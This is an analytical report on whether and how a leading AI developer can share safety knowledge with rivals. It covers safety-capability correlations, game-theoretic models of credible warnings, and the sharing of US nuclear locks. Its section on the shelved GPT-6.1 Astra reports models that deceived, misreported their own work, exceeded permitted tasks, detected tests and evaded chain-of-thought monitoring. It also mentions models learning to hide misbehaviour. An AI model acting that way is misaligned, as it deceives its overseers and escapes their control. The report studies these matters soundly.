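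*Evaluations* test what a model can do, and testing for a dangerous ability means getting the model's best performance. The techniques for this can also be useful outside testing. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build this instruction into their reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress. Unlike tests for false or biased answers, tests involving cyberattacks or biological weapons need specialist knowledge that governments guard closely. Joint testing can give a rival access to the model, though Bucknall and colleagues think serious abuse is unlikely to go completely unnoticed.

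*Infrastructure* includes testing software and shared computing clusters. It is risky because it has so many uses. A cluster that two countries build for safety research could also train AI for weapons, and general research software can speed up any research. The effect on capability may be small, since developers already have similar tools, and the partners might notice misuse of a system they share. But connecting that system to existing infrastructure may reveal sensitive details, and a partner could tamper with the shared system.

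All of these ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure how much any recipient's systems improved. No rating is high partly because none of the four areas covers training methods such as RLHF, where leakage is clearest. Protocols score well largely because they contain what both sides already know, so a laggard learns little from them about the leader's own discoveries. The paper doesn't try to compare the benefits of the four areas, so a leader that chose what to share by these ratings alone might pick the safest subjects and help very little.

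### Do safer models have to be more capable?

Measurements are scarcer, but several teams have compared models' scores on safety and capability tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. It then measured how closely the models' capability ranking matched their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% would mean the same order, and −100% the reverse. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average.

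Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. Among chat models, the correlation was 82% for a test of whether models recognise everyday moral considerations and 81% for a test of whether they repeat common misconceptions. A developer could raise either score just by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which is the *safetywashing* of the title. On some other tests, more capable models tended to score worse. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, had correlations between −28% and −43%. More capable models were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear (−67%), and they tended to know more that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks (−81% to −88%).

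These figures compare different models, so they don't measure leakage directly. A high correlation may only show that more capable models do better on the safety test. Measuring leakage would require applying a safety method to a model and comparing its capability before and after, as Ouyang and colleagues did with GPT-3. Still, if the only evidence for a safety method is a higher score on a test of common misconceptions, the method probably also gives its recipient a more accurate model.

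Later studies looked more at what models do than at what they know, and found a weaker link between general capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 (10% on the scale used above). Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most inclined to act dangerously, while Claude 4 Sonnet was nearly as capable but much less inclined to do so.

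The capability measure in that study was LMArena, a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Ren and colleagues had used the same ranking, under its earlier name, as a measure of *alignment*, and found that it correlated with capability at 62%. RLHF trains models to give answers that people prefer, and people prefer answers that are both well-behaved and competent, so the same votes could be used to measure either alignment or capability.

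Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that scored higher on two knowledge tests were better at completing simulated retail tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44) and hardly any better at resisting jailbreaks (0.08). With about 40 models, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34, though chance could explain both changes. Samples this small can easily mislead. The team at first found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, but it disappeared when they had 18.

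The scoring rule can also change the answer. In R-Judge, one of the tests they examined, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score, called F1, combines two things: how many of the model's "unsafe" labels are correct, and how many of the unsafe records it catches. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a model that labels every record unsafe scores

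2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this useless model gets an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 real models did worse, even though they could all tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. F1 correlated at 0.76 with one of the knowledge tests, but the share of safe records that models labelled correctly correlated at only 0.16. The same answers can therefore suggest a large overlap between safety and capability or almost none, depending on the measure.

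So a leader can't look up how much a safety method will add to a recipient's capabilities. The most useful distinction in these studies is between a model's knowledge and its inclinations. Methods that help a model recognise dangers or get facts right are likely to make it more capable, while methods that change its inclinations may not. But RLHF changed GPT-3's inclinations and also made it a much better product.

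### Telling one rival or telling everyone

OpenAI gave RLHF to every possible recipient at once by publishing it. Critics of openness argue that publishing such work makes races between developers closer. Suppose a dangerous system depends on a few key ideas, followed by a long period of engineering. If the leader keeps its ideas secret, its rivals have to find them before they can start engineering. When everyone publishes, all the developers can start at about the same time. A leader with a six-month head start can spend four months on safety tests and still finish first, but not if publication cuts the head start to two months.

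In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered openness about code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the long term, he thought openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good. He was more worried about openness about code, science and possibly capabilities, because it could make the race to develop advanced AI so close that any developer using a safety method that took time or reduced performance would lose. He also thought the value of openness might depend on whether the aim was to benefit people alive today, who have more to gain from fast progress, or future generations.

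Some safety techniques also improve capabilities, which makes Bostrom's distinction between safety and capability knowledge hard to apply. RLHF, for example, was a safety technique that also helped companies build better products. Bostrom's case for openness about safety is strongest for techniques that do little to improve performance.

One argument for publishing is that a leader doesn't know everyone who needs its safety knowledge. If any developer can cause a disaster, even one that is behind, telling only the nearest rival leaves the others without knowledge that could help them prevent one. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, which is why Bucknall and colleagues want verification tools developed in the open. They point out that countries have worked together on encryption standards while keeping their own systems secure. Secrecy also concentrates power. Ouyang and colleagues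 note that restricting language models to a few organisations would shut most people out of the technology, but they also warn that the harmful uses of a model are hard to limit once it is open.

Whether publication helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on who can use the information first. The maker of ordinary software can often send every user a fix for a security hole within days, so publishing the hole and the fix together usually helps defenders more. A weakness that comes from a model's training may take much longer to fix, and a developer can't recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Publishing a new way to bypass a model's safeguards could therefore help attackers for some time.

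Accidents are different because they usually involve no attacker. No developer wants its own models to learn to hide misbehaviour, so a public warning that training on chains of thought can teach them to do so helps careful developers and gives reckless ones little to exploit. The case for publishing such warnings looks much stronger than the case against. The case for publishing training methods that also improve products is weaker.

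The argument about tighter races has a weakness too, because it depends on followers being held back by a lack of ideas. If they lack computing power or skilled engineers instead, publishing an idea helps them catch up less. And if Gan's inferred figure is right and most of a follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads anyway, secrecy may not have protected the leader's lead for long. Publishing would then reduce that lead by less than critics fear, though it would also teach followers less that was new.

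### Leakage by form

The form in which the leader shares its knowledge affects how much leaks, whether it shares with one rival or with everyone.

| Form of knowledge | What the sources establish or judge | Inference about leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Bucknall and colleagues judge all four risks of protocols, including incident-reporting rules, to be minimal. | Low. The recipient avoids a mistake and learns a little about what the leader has tried. |
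| General concept | The United States could explain early PALs without compromising sensitive weapons information, according to Bucknall and colleagues. | Low for a lock. High for a training idea that good engineers can rebuild from a short description. |
| Written protocol | Bucknall and colleagues judge all four risks to be minimal. | Very low, partly because both sides already know much of the content. |
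| Written training method | Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred a small model tuned with RLHF to an untuned one over 100 times larger. | High if the method makes models more useful, unless the recipient would soon have found it alone. |
| Written evaluation method | Bucknall and colleagues judge the risk of advancing a rival to be minimal to moderate. | Low for a test of bias. Higher for techniques that draw out a model's full ability. |
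| Code or device | Bucknall and colleagues judge the risk that shared infrastructure advances a rival to be minimal to moderate. | Low for a device with one purpose. Higher for general research software. |
| Hands-on help | Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint testing may give a partner privileged access to models and testing systems. | Probably the highest, because visitors pick up know-how that the leader doesn't realise it is sharing. |
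| Use of a system without its design | Ouyang and colleagues note that the owner can monitor use and cut off anyone who misuses the system. | Low for the design, but the recipient still gains from whatever work the system does for it. |

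## Whether the weaker party can believe what it is told

A warning reveals little, but it helps only if the recipient believes it. Suppose a leader tells a rival that a certain training method is dangerous. If that is true and the rival drops the method, both are safer. But dropping the method also delays the rival, which benefits the leader even if the method was safe. The rival therefore has reason to doubt the warning even when the leader is honest, because an honest warning looks the same as a dishonest one.

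### What an unchecked warning can convey

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model, in which a sender who knows more sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. In this report, the leader is the sender and the recipient is the receiver.

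Suppose the danger of the method is a number between 0 and 1. The leader knows the number, and the recipient thinks every value is equally likely. After hearing the leader's message, the recipient chooses a level of caution, which it wants to equal the danger. The leader wants the caution to be higher by a fixed amount *b*, which both sides know. The leader may want this because it benefits from a slower rival, or because it would suffer part of the harm from an accident, so *b* measures a difference in interests, not dishonesty. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the caution chosen and the caution it wanted.

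Precise reports can't stay credible. Say *b* is 0.05 and the recipient believes exact figures. A leader that has found a danger of 0.40 would then report 0.45. The recipient would learn to subtract 0.05, the leader would start reporting 0.50, and eventually the figures would mean nothing. Vague messages are more credible because a leader that wants to exaggerate has to jump to the next category, which may produce more caution than even the leader wants. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in.

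A recipient that knows only the interval does best by choosing the caution at its midpoint. At the border between two intervals, the leader must be indifferent between the two messages, and this makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length *x*, their lengths add up to

*Nx* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *x* must be above zero, the leader can send *N* different messages only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. When *b* is 0.05, this expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the leader can send at most three.

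| Message | Danger it covers | Caution the recipient chooses |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Medium" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "High" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A leader that knows the danger is 0.10 wants the recipient's caution to be 0.15. If the leader says "low", the recipient's caution will be about 0.08 below that level, and if it says "medium", 0.15 above. So it says "low", which is true. Having these three words available cuts the recipient's typical error (the root mean square) by more than half, from 0.29 without any message to 0.13.

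With *b* at 0.25, even two messages are impossible, because the expression for two is exactly 1. The recipient chooses caution of 0.5 whatever the leader says. Both sides want far more caution at a danger of 0.9 than at 0.1, but the leader has no believable way to say which of the two it has found.

Unverifiable warnings carry coarse information when interests are close, and none when they are far apart. When *b* is 0.05, the leader can convey at most three different messages, and it may convey none, because there is always another equilibrium in which the recipient ignores everything. Not being believed also hurts the leader. With *b* at 0.25, its average loss is about 0.15 when the recipient ignores it, but would be 0.06 if it could bind itself to tell the truth.

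The table also shows that "high" covers more than half of the range and "low" only about an eighth, so a leader known to favour caution is most precise when it reassures. If a leading developer says that a widely feared method turned out to be harmless, its rivals should take that more seriously than a warning, but unfortunately safety knowledge consists largely of warnings.

For most pairs of developers, nobody can put a number on *b*. It should be small between allied testing institutes. It is probably largest between a leader and its closest rival, because the leader would benefit most from delaying that rival. The closest rival is also the most likely to build the dangerous system soon, so it most needs the warning and has the strongest reason to discount it.

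### Evidence that the recipient can check

A leader that can show evidence is in a much better position to be believed. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who could keep quiet about the quality of their goods but could not lie about it. Buyers assumed the worst of a silent seller, so sellers revealed what they knew.

The same logic applies to a leader that always wants more caution. Suppose the danger is equally likely to be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the leader can prove the true figure. If it never showed its proof, the recipient would assume the average, 0.5, so a leader with proof of 0.75 or 1 would rather show it. The recipient would then infer from silence that the danger was at most 0.5, with an average of 0.25, so a leader with proof of 0.5 would show it too. By the same reasoning, a leader with proof of 0.25 would also show it, and the recipient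 could conclude from silence that there was no danger. The leader's interest in caution makes its cheap talk uninformative, but leads it to reveal the truth when it has proof.

This reasoning assumes that the recipient knows the leader has evidence, though not what it shows, and that the leader's only possible reason for silence is having nothing alarming to show. Neither assumption is safe in AI. OpenAI's leaders didn't know about their agents' message board in July 2026, so a rival could have learned nothing from their silence about it. A leader may also withhold evidence because it reveals valuable training methods, so the recipient can't infer much from silence.

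The recipient must also be able to check what it is told, and a capability gap can make that impossible. To test the warning about chains of thought, a laggard could train two small models, reward only one for innocent-looking reasoning, and compare how they behave. But this test can't reveal the problem if it appears only in models larger than the laggard can train. The laggard may also lack the computing power to repeat the experiment, or people skilled enough to tell hidden misbehaviour from an ordinary mistake.

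A test that finds no fault is then hard to interpret. In an invented example, a recipient thinks a warning is as likely to be true as false. If the warning is true, a well-equipped recipient's test reveals the fault 90% of the time and a poorly equipped one's only 20% of the time. If it is false, either test wrongly shows a fault 5% of the time. When the test finds nothing, the well-equipped recipient should lower its belief in the warning from 50% to about 10%. The poorly equipped one should lower it only to about 46%, so it has learned almost nothing for its effort. A positive result would have helped either recipient, but the poorly equipped one will seldom get one.

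The leader could hand over its own test records, but the recipient would have to trust that they are genuine and complete. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that technology companies can mislead without saying anything untrue, for example by stressing a product's good score on one measure and leaving out poor scores on related ones. Repeated deception normally stops working because listeners stop believing the signal. But Rosenstock argues that it can persist where one side always knows more, and the most advanced knowledge of AI accumulates inside companies. Outside evaluators whom both sides trust might check the records for the recipient.

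The economist Kenneth Arrow described a related difficulty in 1962. A buyer can't tell what information is worth until it has the information, and by then it has no need to pay. A gift avoids the problem of payment, but the recipient still has to decide whether to spend months of its researchers' time on a method before it knows whether the method is any good. A leader that wants something in return also has a problem. To prove that a particular way of training produces deceptive models, it may have to describe the training, which could be exactly what the rival wants. Starting with a small warning that is easy to test seems sensible, because if the warning turns out to be true, the recipient has some reason to spend effort on the next one.

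### Paying to be believed

If the recipient can't check a warning, the leader can try to back it with a *costly signal*, an act that would not be worthwhile for an insincere party. Rosenstock gives the example of Thomson's gazelles, which jump high when they see a predator. The jump shows that a gazelle would be hard to catch, and a slow one can't fake it. The bright colours of poisonous frogs are easier to fake, and some harmless frogs have them. Published ethical principles are more like the colours, since a company can publish them without meaning them.

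The obvious costly signal for an AI developer is to act on its own warning. Suppose releasing a new model would earn the leader 10, but would also do it 15 of damage if the model is dangerous. If the leader withholds the model and says why, its rivals slow down, which is worth 4 to the leader. The leader therefore does better to withhold the model if it believes the model is dangerous (4 against −5) and to release it if it knows the model is safe (10 against 4). Rivals that see it withhold the model can therefore believe the warning.

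Withholding the model doesn't prove sincerity if the sacrifice is too small. If the model had been worth only 3, an insincere leader would also have withheld it, because slowing its rivals would have been worth more. In general, withholding proves sincerity only if the leader gives up more than it gains from being believed. But if it has to give up more than that gain plus the damage it avoids, even a sincere leader would release the model.

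Destroying something of value can also convey information, but it is a poor deal for the sender. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) studies senders who can "burn money" as well as talk. In the earlier example with *b* at 0.25, a leader that wants the recipient to believe the danger is exactly θ has to burn 2*b*θ, measured in the same units as its loss. For a danger of 0.8 it burns 0.40, and its total loss is 0.46. If the recipient had ignored the leader and chosen caution of 0.5, the leader's loss would have been 0.30. The leader would be better off ignored at every danger strictly between 0 and 1, but it can't get that result by burning nothing, because recipients who expect leaders to burn money would conclude that there is no danger.

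Withholding a dangerous model is a better signal than burning money because a sincere leader also avoids the damage the model would cause. Kartik proved that as the most a sender can burn shrinks to zero, the possible equilibria approach those of cheap talk, so a leader shouldn't expect a token sacrifice to make its claims much more believable.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI made a sacrifice of this kind on 28 September 2026, when it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου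 τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* adds that it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, so OpenAI was holding back an improvement.

Commentators with quite different politics gave OpenAI credit and read the shelving as a costly signal. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thought the decision showed that OpenAI took its duty to limit harm seriously, and that it added weight to the company's calls to "pace" AI development. He objected that a private company should not be the one deciding. RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) is far less friendly to safety campaigners, but it also concluded that OpenAI had "left a product on the table".

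The next day, at its developers' conference, OpenAI upgraded Sol, a cheaper model, to GPT-6.1, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers another model called GPT-6.1 Terra, followed on 26 October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reported that OpenAI hoped to build later models on the shelved one's base. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Shelving the earlier model therefore made customers wait between about two and a half and seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October it was due.

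OpenAI also stood to gain from looking careful. Digital Trends notes that a Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, and that Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June. Ordinary quality control might also have led to the same decision, since few customers want an assistant that misreports its own work.

The test of OpenAI's sincerity is the loss it expected in September, when it may not have known that a replacement would be ready by mid-November. Bloomberg describes it as locked in a "heated battle" with Anthropic for business customers, where even a month's delay could hurt. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems for a time, so shelving the model was not its only sacrifice. All this is decent evidence that OpenAI thought the model fell short of its standard, but weaker evidence that it would accept a large loss for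 safety, because nobody saw it do so.

OpenAI's sacrifice made its statement easier to believe, but a rival hoping to learn from the episode would also want to know what went wrong, and OpenAI gave few details. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says that the original newspaper report did not name them. Without the tests or the model, no rival could repeat the result or tell whether its own training had the same fault.

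*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI's published safety report on the models that replaced GPT-6.1 Astra. The new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That sounds close to one of the two faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, though leaving out an obstacle may be a milder fault than misstating what one did. Without comparable scores for the shelved model, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed most of the problem or relaxed its standard.

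In the same report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of detecting when it was being tested, and it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. A model that detects a test may behave well only during the test. So a leader can be sincere about its models and still be wrong, and no sacrifice it makes can reassure a recipient that it is right.

### Whose interest the warnings serve

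Many people suspect that leading laboratories warn about AI because it suits them. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, and that lobbyists were using this fear to argue for damaging laws. RedState notes that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has also questioned some of the warnings. But Huang has a financial interest too, because Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

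The suspicion that "too dangerous to release" is good advertising also has a precedent. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, and critics called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Rosenstock warns that a signal loses its meaning once people are rewarded for sending it, a problem the next developer to withhold a model will face.

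One reply is that some of the people giving warnings have given something up. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, answered Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. Leaving a job makes a warning more credible, though Hinton gave up fairly little because he was 75 and near retirement. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after about four months and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. RedState objected that a communications firm with ties to the AI-safety movement was working with him, but conceded that this did not prove his predictions wrong.

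The companies say they want rules for everyone. Reporter.gr quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who promised to work with Florida and other states on policies that would apply to the whole industry. Such rules would bind OpenAI too, so it gives something up by asking for them. They could still suit a leader very well, because it would lose its lead by stopping alone but keep more of it by persuading everybody to stop together. Rivals should therefore be more impressed that OpenAI slowed down first than that it called for a general slowdown.

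Even if the self-interest objection holds, the recipient should not conclude that there is no danger. If a leader would issue the same warning whether or not it was true, the warning carries no information, and the recipient should keep its earlier belief. In the example with *b* at 0.25, the recipient ignores the leader and still chooses caution of 0.5. A laggard that treats every warning from a rival as a trick, and speeds up because of it, is making a mistake under this model.

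Developers also have an interest in playing dangers down, since they have products to sell. Rosenstock recalls how the tobacco and oil industries exaggerated doubts about the harm they did. A public warning reaches customers and regulators as well as rivals, so a developer that exaggerates a danger to slow its rivals may also frighten its customers. The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that this risk can make a public message believable even when a private message to one audience would not be. That favours warning rivals in public, at least when the warning contains nothing that would help an attacker.

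Despite these doubts, a weaker party has good reason to believe the warning about training on chains of thought. OpenAI and Anthropic made the mistake themselves, which is embarrassing to admit. The warning asks rivals to give up one practice, not to slow down in general, so the leader gains little if they believe it. A laggard with modest computing power can at least try to reproduce the problem. A general warning that frontier AI is becoming too dangerous has none of these advantages, even if true.

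## How American nuclear safety devices were shared and withheld, 1961 to 2007

A safety device is harder to share than a warning, because someone has to build it and make it work in the recipient's own machines. A recipient that believes a warning only has to stop doing the dangerous thing. The United States faced this problem with four nuclear powers between 1961 and 2007. It told the Soviet Union about coded locks at a very tense point in the Cold War, refused to share them with China and Pakistan, and later developed safety systems with Russia.

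In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) compares the four cases and explains them by the complexity of the technology. Alliances alone don't explain them, because the United States shared safety knowledge with the Soviet Union in 1962. A government can share a simple device as a concept, because competent engineers who know what it does can build their own. A complex device requires tacit knowledge, and helping someone install it reveals a lot about the weapon around it. Ding therefore expects complex devices to spread only where engineers from the two countries have an established relationship.

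### How the lock became part of the weapon

In late 1960, members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs mounted on allied aircraft, with little more than an American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off with one. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos weapons physicist who travelled with them, became an early advocate of putting a lock on the bombs. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks, called permissive action links (PALs), for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

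The early PALs were coded switches that interrupted the weapon's arming circuit until someone entered the right code. A four-digit code has 10,000 combinations, so a thief who tried one every ten seconds would need at most 28 hours. Later PALs had longer codes and could disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses. A thief might also try to wire around the switch, so designers put it deep inside the warhead, where it was hard to reach without damaging an essential part.

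These improvements turned the PAL from an accessory into part of the warhead's design. To help another country fit a modern PAL, an American engineer would need to know how that country's warhead is laid out and which signals set it off. The foreign engineers would learn from the advice how American warheads are laid out. Neither side had to reveal much with the coded switches of 1962.

### The Soviet Union: a public speech

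The Kennedy administration wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too, since a Soviet officer acting without orders could start a war as easily as an American one. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech at a conference in Michigan. The administration did not send engineers to Moscow, but American and Soviet scientists could also talk privately through Pugwash, an international network that meets informally to discuss how to reduce the risk of war.

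The speech explained what the locks did without describing their circuits. It was also fairly easy to believe, because the United States was paying to put the locks on its own weapons. Soviet engineers who liked the idea could build the lock from their own parts, so they did not need to trust an American device.

Nobody has shown that the speech changed Soviet weapons. By the end of the Cold War, Western specialists believed that most Soviet long-range weapons had some kind of blocking device. But Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep control of their officers, and their engineers could have thought of a coded switch themselves. The case is good evidence that a government can share a simple device with an enemy at little risk, but weak evidence that sharing it made anyone safer.

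### China: many visits and no locks

China asked for help with PALs well before the 1990s, the period Ding studies. In 1982, Agnew, who had left Los Alamos for private industry, became the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, recounts that Agnew brought a Chinese request for the technology back to Washington. Officials at the Department of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

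By then McNaughton's speech had been in print for almost 20 years, so the Chinese engineers could have learned the concept from it. Their request suggests that they wanted practical help, which fits Ding's distinction, though they may also have been testing how far the Americans would cooperate.

Ding counts nine laboratory visits in the 1990s and describes further Chinese requests for PALs. American scientists came away from such visits worried about the safety of China's warheads. In 1994, Hecker and his colleagues concluded that China had built its warheads mainly for reliability and depended on careful handling for safety. The warheads apparently lacked *one-point safety*, which means that no significant nuclear explosion occurs if the explosive around the nuclear material goes off by accident at any single point. They also seemed to lack insensitive explosives, which are much harder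 to set off by accident.

These features are even harder to share than a modern PAL, because they depend on the shape and materials of the warhead. China developed them through its own nuclear tests. According to Hecker, China claimed that a test in July 1996 showed it could use insensitive explosives. The same test series also produced smaller and lighter warheads, the kind that lets one missile carry several. An American who had helped with the safety work would have found it hard to avoid helping China make its warheads smaller and lighter.

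Hecker nevertheless recommended cooperation on warhead safety in 1994, along with basic science, which he considered the best place to start building trust. The State Department limited the programme to preventing the spread of weapons and keeping track of nuclear material. A group from six government bodies oversaw it. The laboratories did useful work within these limits, including a week-long demonstration of equipment for guarding and tracking nuclear material, held in Beijing in June 1998. But Hecker says they lost the close ties they had built with Chinese weapons scientists.

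A committee of the House of Representatives led by Christopher Cox then investigated Chinese espionage and concluded, in a report completed in January 1999, that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. The committee also accused China of using the laboratory programme to gather intelligence, which independent experts disputed (Brandt and Hecker, 2023, *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*). China's weapons laboratories broke off direct contact with the American ones.

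### Pakistan: fences, training and a feared kill switch

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials feared that terrorists might steal one. *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* puts American help at about $100 million in training and equipment, roughly 1% of all American aid to Pakistan over the same period. The Stimson Center puts it at more than $100 million from 2001 to 2007, so some of the money came after 2003, when Ding's case ends. The programme was classified, but in 2007 the *New York Times* reported that the equipment ranged from night-vision goggles to helicopters.

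The United States did not share permissive action links (PALs) with Pakistan. Some American officials worried that the technology would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. The Pakistanis worried that an American device might contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States disable their weapons.

A modern PAL makes this fear almost impossible to dispel. Suppose the maker has added a secret second code of 12 digits that disables the weapon. Even if the lock allowed unlimited guesses, a buyer trying one code per second would need nearly 32,000 years to try them all. The buyer could take the lock apart, but a good lock is designed to resist that. The maker could hand over the complete design, but that would give away what it wanted to protect, and the buyer would still have to check that the device matched the drawings.

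Help with guards and training avoids the problem because no American part goes into the warhead, but fences and guards do little to stop a crew that already has a weapon. Luongo and Salik, in *Building Confidence in Pakistan's Nuclear Security*, quote President Pervez Musharraf's assurance that Pakistan's weapons were under "total custodial controls". Outsiders had no way to check this. Pakistani officials have also said that the country developed its own coded locks.

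### Russia: engineers who knew each other

The Russian case began with an experiment in 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site to measure the force of a nuclear explosion. The experiment was meant to test whether the two countries could verify a treaty limiting nuclear tests, but it also brought together weapons scientists who had spent their careers working against each other. Hecker first visited the Russian weapons laboratories in 1992, and by the end of 1994 the two governments had agreed on an exchange about the safety and security of warheads.

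In Ding's account, this relationship made it possible to share much more complex technology than the coded switches of the 1960s. The two sides worked together on a monitoring system called TOBOS. A speech can't transfer the knowledge this takes, because a monitoring system has to suit its users' containers, buildings and routines, and many of its faults appear only when someone tries it out. Joint development also makes a backdoor less of a worry, because the recipient's engineers know what went into the system.

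Scientific cooperation between the United States and Russia was unusually broad. The Stimson Center says more than 100,000 former Soviet scientists took part in peaceful research with the West under the American programme to secure the Soviet arsenal. Russian laboratories were desperately short of money, and American officials feared what might happen if the scientists went unpaid.

Russia also had long experience with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and about 45 by China. Hecker writes that the Americans worked with the Russians as peers, whereas China would clearly have had more to learn. The most successful of Ding's cases therefore had the smallest capability gap, so it may be a poor guide to helping a recipient that is far behind.

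### Saying only whether someone is on the right track

Engineers can sometimes help without explaining their own designs by using *negative guidance*, in which the recipient describes its plans and the engineers say only whether those plans are on the right track. Ding traces this method to American help for France. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in 1989 that American officials had used it since the early 1970s to get around legal limits on sharing weapon designs.

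Even such short answers can save the recipient a lot of work. Suppose French engineers had eight possible designs, only one of which would work, and needed six months to try each. Finding the right one by trying them in random order would take 27 months on average. If the Americans said yes or no to each design at the start, it would take six.

The giver can limit what it reveals by limiting the number of questions. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the possibilities, so three answers can pick out one design from eight, and ten can pick out one from 1,024. In practice the recipient will learn less, because it has to think of the right design before the giver can approve it. This protects the giver's secrets, but it makes negative guidance of little use to a recipient too far behind to ask good questions.

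The French example should make a cautious leader hesitate. The Americans used negative guidance to help an ally improve its missiles and warheads, and it worked well enough that both sides continued. The method limits how fast knowledge leaks, but it doesn't separate safety knowledge from performance knowledge, so the experts have to do that themselves by refusing to answer some questions.

Negative guidance would have solved Pakistan's backdoor problem, since Pakistani engineers would have built the lock themselves. But they would have had to describe their warheads to the Americans, and a government that fears a kill switch is unlikely to want to explain how its weapons work. Pakistan would also have had to trust the answers, since an American expert who falsely said "wrong track" could waste months of its engineers' time. France was an ally, so it had less reason to fear revealing its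 designs or being misled.

### Whether locks make weapons readier to fire

Peter Feaver and Jeffrey Lewis, who study nuclear weapons policy, have raised a different objection to sharing PALs. A government without these locks may keep its warheads apart from its missiles, so that a thief or a rebellious officer would have to seize both and put them together. With the locks, it may feel safe enough to give complete weapons to troops in the field, which would be a case of risk compensation.

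Pakistan was thought to keep its weapons in pieces in peacetime, so the objection seemed to apply there. But a government that expected an attack would probably assemble its weapons and spread them out, which is when a lock would be most useful.

Which side is right depends on how much longer the weapons would stay assembled if they had locks. If a lock removes four-fifths of the danger from an assembled weapon, and a weapon in pieces poses negligible danger, the lock does net harm only if the weapon spends more than five times as long assembled as it would without one. If Pakistan would otherwise assemble its weapons for one week every ten years, it could assemble them for almost five weeks with locks and still be safer. If it kept them assembled permanently because they had locks, it would be far worse off.

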